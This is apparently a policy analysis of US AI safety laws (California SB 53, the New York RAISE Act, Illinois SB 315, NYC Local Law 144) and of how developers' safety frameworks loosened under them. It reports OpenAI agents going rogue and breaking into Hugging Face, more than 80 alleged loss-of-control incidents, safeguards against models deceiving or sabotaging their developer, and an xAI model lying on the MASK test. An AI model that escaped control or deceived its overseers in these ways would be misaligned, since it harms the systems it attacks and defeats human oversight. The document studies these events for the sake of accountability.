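This design has serious arguments in its favor. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Europe's experience with late standards supports that view. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) adds that companies' disclosures can give later lawmakers better evidence. But the same report says California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the frameworks should be.

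### Why vague promises are safer

SB 53 exposes developers to more legal risk for specific promises in their frameworks than for vague ones, and offers no reward for being specific. For example, a developer might promise to stop training if a model passes a named test, until outside experts have approved its safeguards. Before 2026, breaking that promise would have embarrassed the company. Now it could also lead to a lawsuit. If the developer had said only that it would consider appropriate measures, it would be hard to show that it had broken its word.

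A $1 million fine gives a company little reason to keep an expensive promise, and probably little reason to rewrite one. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, puts Anthropic's annual revenue rate at nearly $20 billion, so $1 million is about 26 minutes of revenue. A company has more to fear from a public ruling that it broke a safety law, or from the internal documents that a lawsuit might reveal.

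A developer can also change a commitment in its framework before it has to act on that commitment. Under SB 53, it must publish a materially changed framework within 30 days, with a justification, but it needs no one's approval. A company that expects its next model to cross a threshold can therefore lawfully raise the threshold first. The new text cannot excuse an earlier breach, so it matters whether the company changed its framework or only clarified what it had always meant.

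### How the frameworks changed

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. The group looks for failures, so its examples are not a fair sample of the industry, but they are specific enough to compare.

| Company | Commitment before 2026 | Early 2026 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | Promise removed from the voluntary policy; a separate document covers SB 53 | Looser on pausing, firmer on regular reporting |
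| OpenAI | Safeguards against misbehaving models at "High" cyber capability | Needed only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | Looser in effect; OpenAI calls it a clarification |
| Google | New tests after a "material increase in performance" | Same commitment, but Google at first relied on an older model's tests | Text unchanged, narrowly applied |

Anthropic's case shows the incentive most clearly. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and said that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Gallagher found the new document much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which was part of the voluntary policy. Anthropic had written in December that SB 53 would ensure such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". The change was not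 quiet, since Anthropic published its reasons, but SB 53 did not prevent it.

SB 53 also forbids a developer from making materially misleading statements anywhere, including in its voluntary policy, about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could be liable for describing a safeguard it does not have, but not for deciding to promise less.

SB 53 is a better explanation for Anthropic's two documents than for the end of its pause promise, which the company blamed mainly on competition. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had given in to it. If he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can make a company's tests less trustworthy, and making the promise legally binding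 would worsen the problem.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework that included commitments to outside audits, but urged the company to reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments".

Google's dispute was over whether a product was new. In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said it had also carried out further evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that the updated mode had run on 3.1 Pro from the start.

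Companies find it harder to reinterpret their own promises when those promises are precise. In August 2025 xAI promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, and said the limit did not apply to coding models. California had not yet enacted SB 53, so the law cannot explain xAI's behavior. But because xAI had published a numerical limit, anyone could see that the model exceeded it.

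None of these companies clearly tightened its limits on dangerous models when the law took effect. But no study appears to have compared all the large developers' frameworks before and after that date, and some developers may have added detail that a watchdog had no reason to report.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. That rating triggers several protections. If OpenAI uses the model widely internally, they include safeguards against the model deceiving OpenAI or sabotaging its work.

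The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without these internal safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It bases its argument on a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI wrote there that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

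| A model rated High in cybersecurity | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Without long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards not required |
| With long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |

The two sides disagree about the rule only in the first row. OpenAI interprets the rule to mean that it complied if the model lacked long-range autonomy, but it acknowledged that it had no robust test for this. It relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. Some evidence in the system card also supports the critics. A US government testing body found that GPT-5.3-Codex was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, though the card does not specify how much human experts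 guided it.

OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model was that capable, but it cited a lack of evidence to treat autonomy as absent. If it had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, the safeguards would have been necessary even on its own reading.

OpenAI would then have struggled to comply, because it monitored the model's internal use only after the fact and wrote that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards against such risks. Whether it broke its framework therefore depends almost entirely on the disputed condition.

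An honest misunderstanding might not be a complete defence. SB 53 excuses a developer's misleading statement if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but the exception does not mention failure to follow a framework. A court would have to decide what the framework meant on the day of the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, said the wording of OpenAI's framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if it was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

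The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026, the state had not announced a case over GPT-5.3-Codex, and no court had ruled on either reading.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The argument returned in July, after the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which lasted about two and a half days. The agents ran on newer models, so the attack cannot settle what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February. But it would be hard to argue that they lacked long-range autonomy. The Midas Project's founder asked where the safeguards were now, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*

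Some experts also thought the models had reached "Critical", the framework's top level, at which OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has set stricter safeguards. Under one definition of that level, a model must find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". The founder conceded that the flaws used in the attack might not meet that definition. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the level and said it was conducting a review.

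*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the attack did not trigger SB 53's duty to report incidents. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. When legislators narrowed the bill, they limited several categories of incident to cases of actual harm.

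California has instead turned to older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The title of his complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53 (California Department of Justice, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). The complaint does allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what SB 53 forbids.

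The older laws allow the state to seek more remedies than SB 53, which provides only for a fine. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, after disclosing 27 publicly. No court has tested these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major developer has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

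### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 sets employers' duties but leaves employers to judge whether those duties apply to them. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The duties were to take effect in January 2023, but the city's consumer and worker protection department was still writing the rules and did not begin enforcement until July.

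The department's rules defined "substantially assist" narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The first draft had also covered using a score to "modify" such conclusions. The department removed that word after public comments, which excluded many cases in which a recruiter adjusts an opinion after seeing a score.

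The law applies if an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight in choosing whom to interview, and a CV and a questionnaire 30% each. If the employer lowers the score's weight to 30% and raises the CV's to 40%, the law no longer applies unless the employer uses the score to overrule the other factors, even though the same software still influences every application. Few recruiters calculate such weights, so an employer can often describe its process in the way that suits it.

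For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers, less than 5% of the total, and notices to applicants from 13. These counts don't give a compliance rate, because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a report uses no automated hiring software, uses it in a way the rules leave out, or is breaking the law.

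If 200 of the 391 employers used tools covered by the law, the 18 reports would mean that 9% of those employers had published an audit. If only 50 did, the figure would be 36%. Wright and colleagues called their result "null compliance" because a missing report does not show whether an employer broke the law or complied with it.

The published audits may also be unrepresentative. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the published ratios were higher than that. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a poor result also had a reason to conclude that the law did not apply to it.

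A regulator can learn more than an outsider because it can ask employers how they use their software. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city had done little of this. The department had received only two complaints in two years, but applicants can hardly complain about software that nobody has told them about. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors could not be sure about these cases because they faced some of the same uncertainty as the students, but the gap suggests that some of the silence came from weak enforcement as well as from narrow rules.

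### New York State, Illinois and the promise of audits

Two more states have followed California's model. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, like SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

Audit requirements have been the hardest provisions to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but that this requirement was dropped after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar duty in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Both states only require developers to disclose whether they use outside evaluators. CSIS concludes that state bills have succeeded when they stayed close to what the industry already did.

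Little is public about how developers are preparing. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that New York has opened registration for them. A developer that already complies in California should have done much of the work for New York, and Anthropic said its compliance framework was meant for other regulatory requirements as well as SB 53. Reporting incidents will take more effort because New York allows 72 hours instead of the 15 days California normally allows. The outside auditors that companies promised under the White House Accord are due a year before Illinois requires any. But the companies made that promise to the federal government, so it is poor evidence that the Illinois law is already changing what they do.

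An audit would address one weakness in California's law, that nobody checks whether a company has followed its framework. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records might have raised the question about long-range autonomy before GPT-5.3-Codex came out, when the company could still have added safeguards or amended the framework. The auditor could also have examined the evidence behind the experts' judgement, which outsiders never saw.

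But auditing a framework does not make it more demanding. Gallagher thinks Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its compliance framework because, in her view, the company designed the framework to be easy to follow. Audits could even give developers more reason to write vague promises, since an auditor can find a breach of a precise promise much more easily. Developers have until the first Illinois audits in 2028 to revise their frameworks.

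Gallagher points to accounting as an alternative. In the United States, an independent board of specialists, rather than the companies themselves, writes the accounting rules under the supervision of the financial regulator. Auditors apply those rules to every company. A similar body for AI could set minimum standards for safety frameworks without asking legislators to write technical tests. But it would need time to agree on those standards, and developers would again have to wait for rules written by others.
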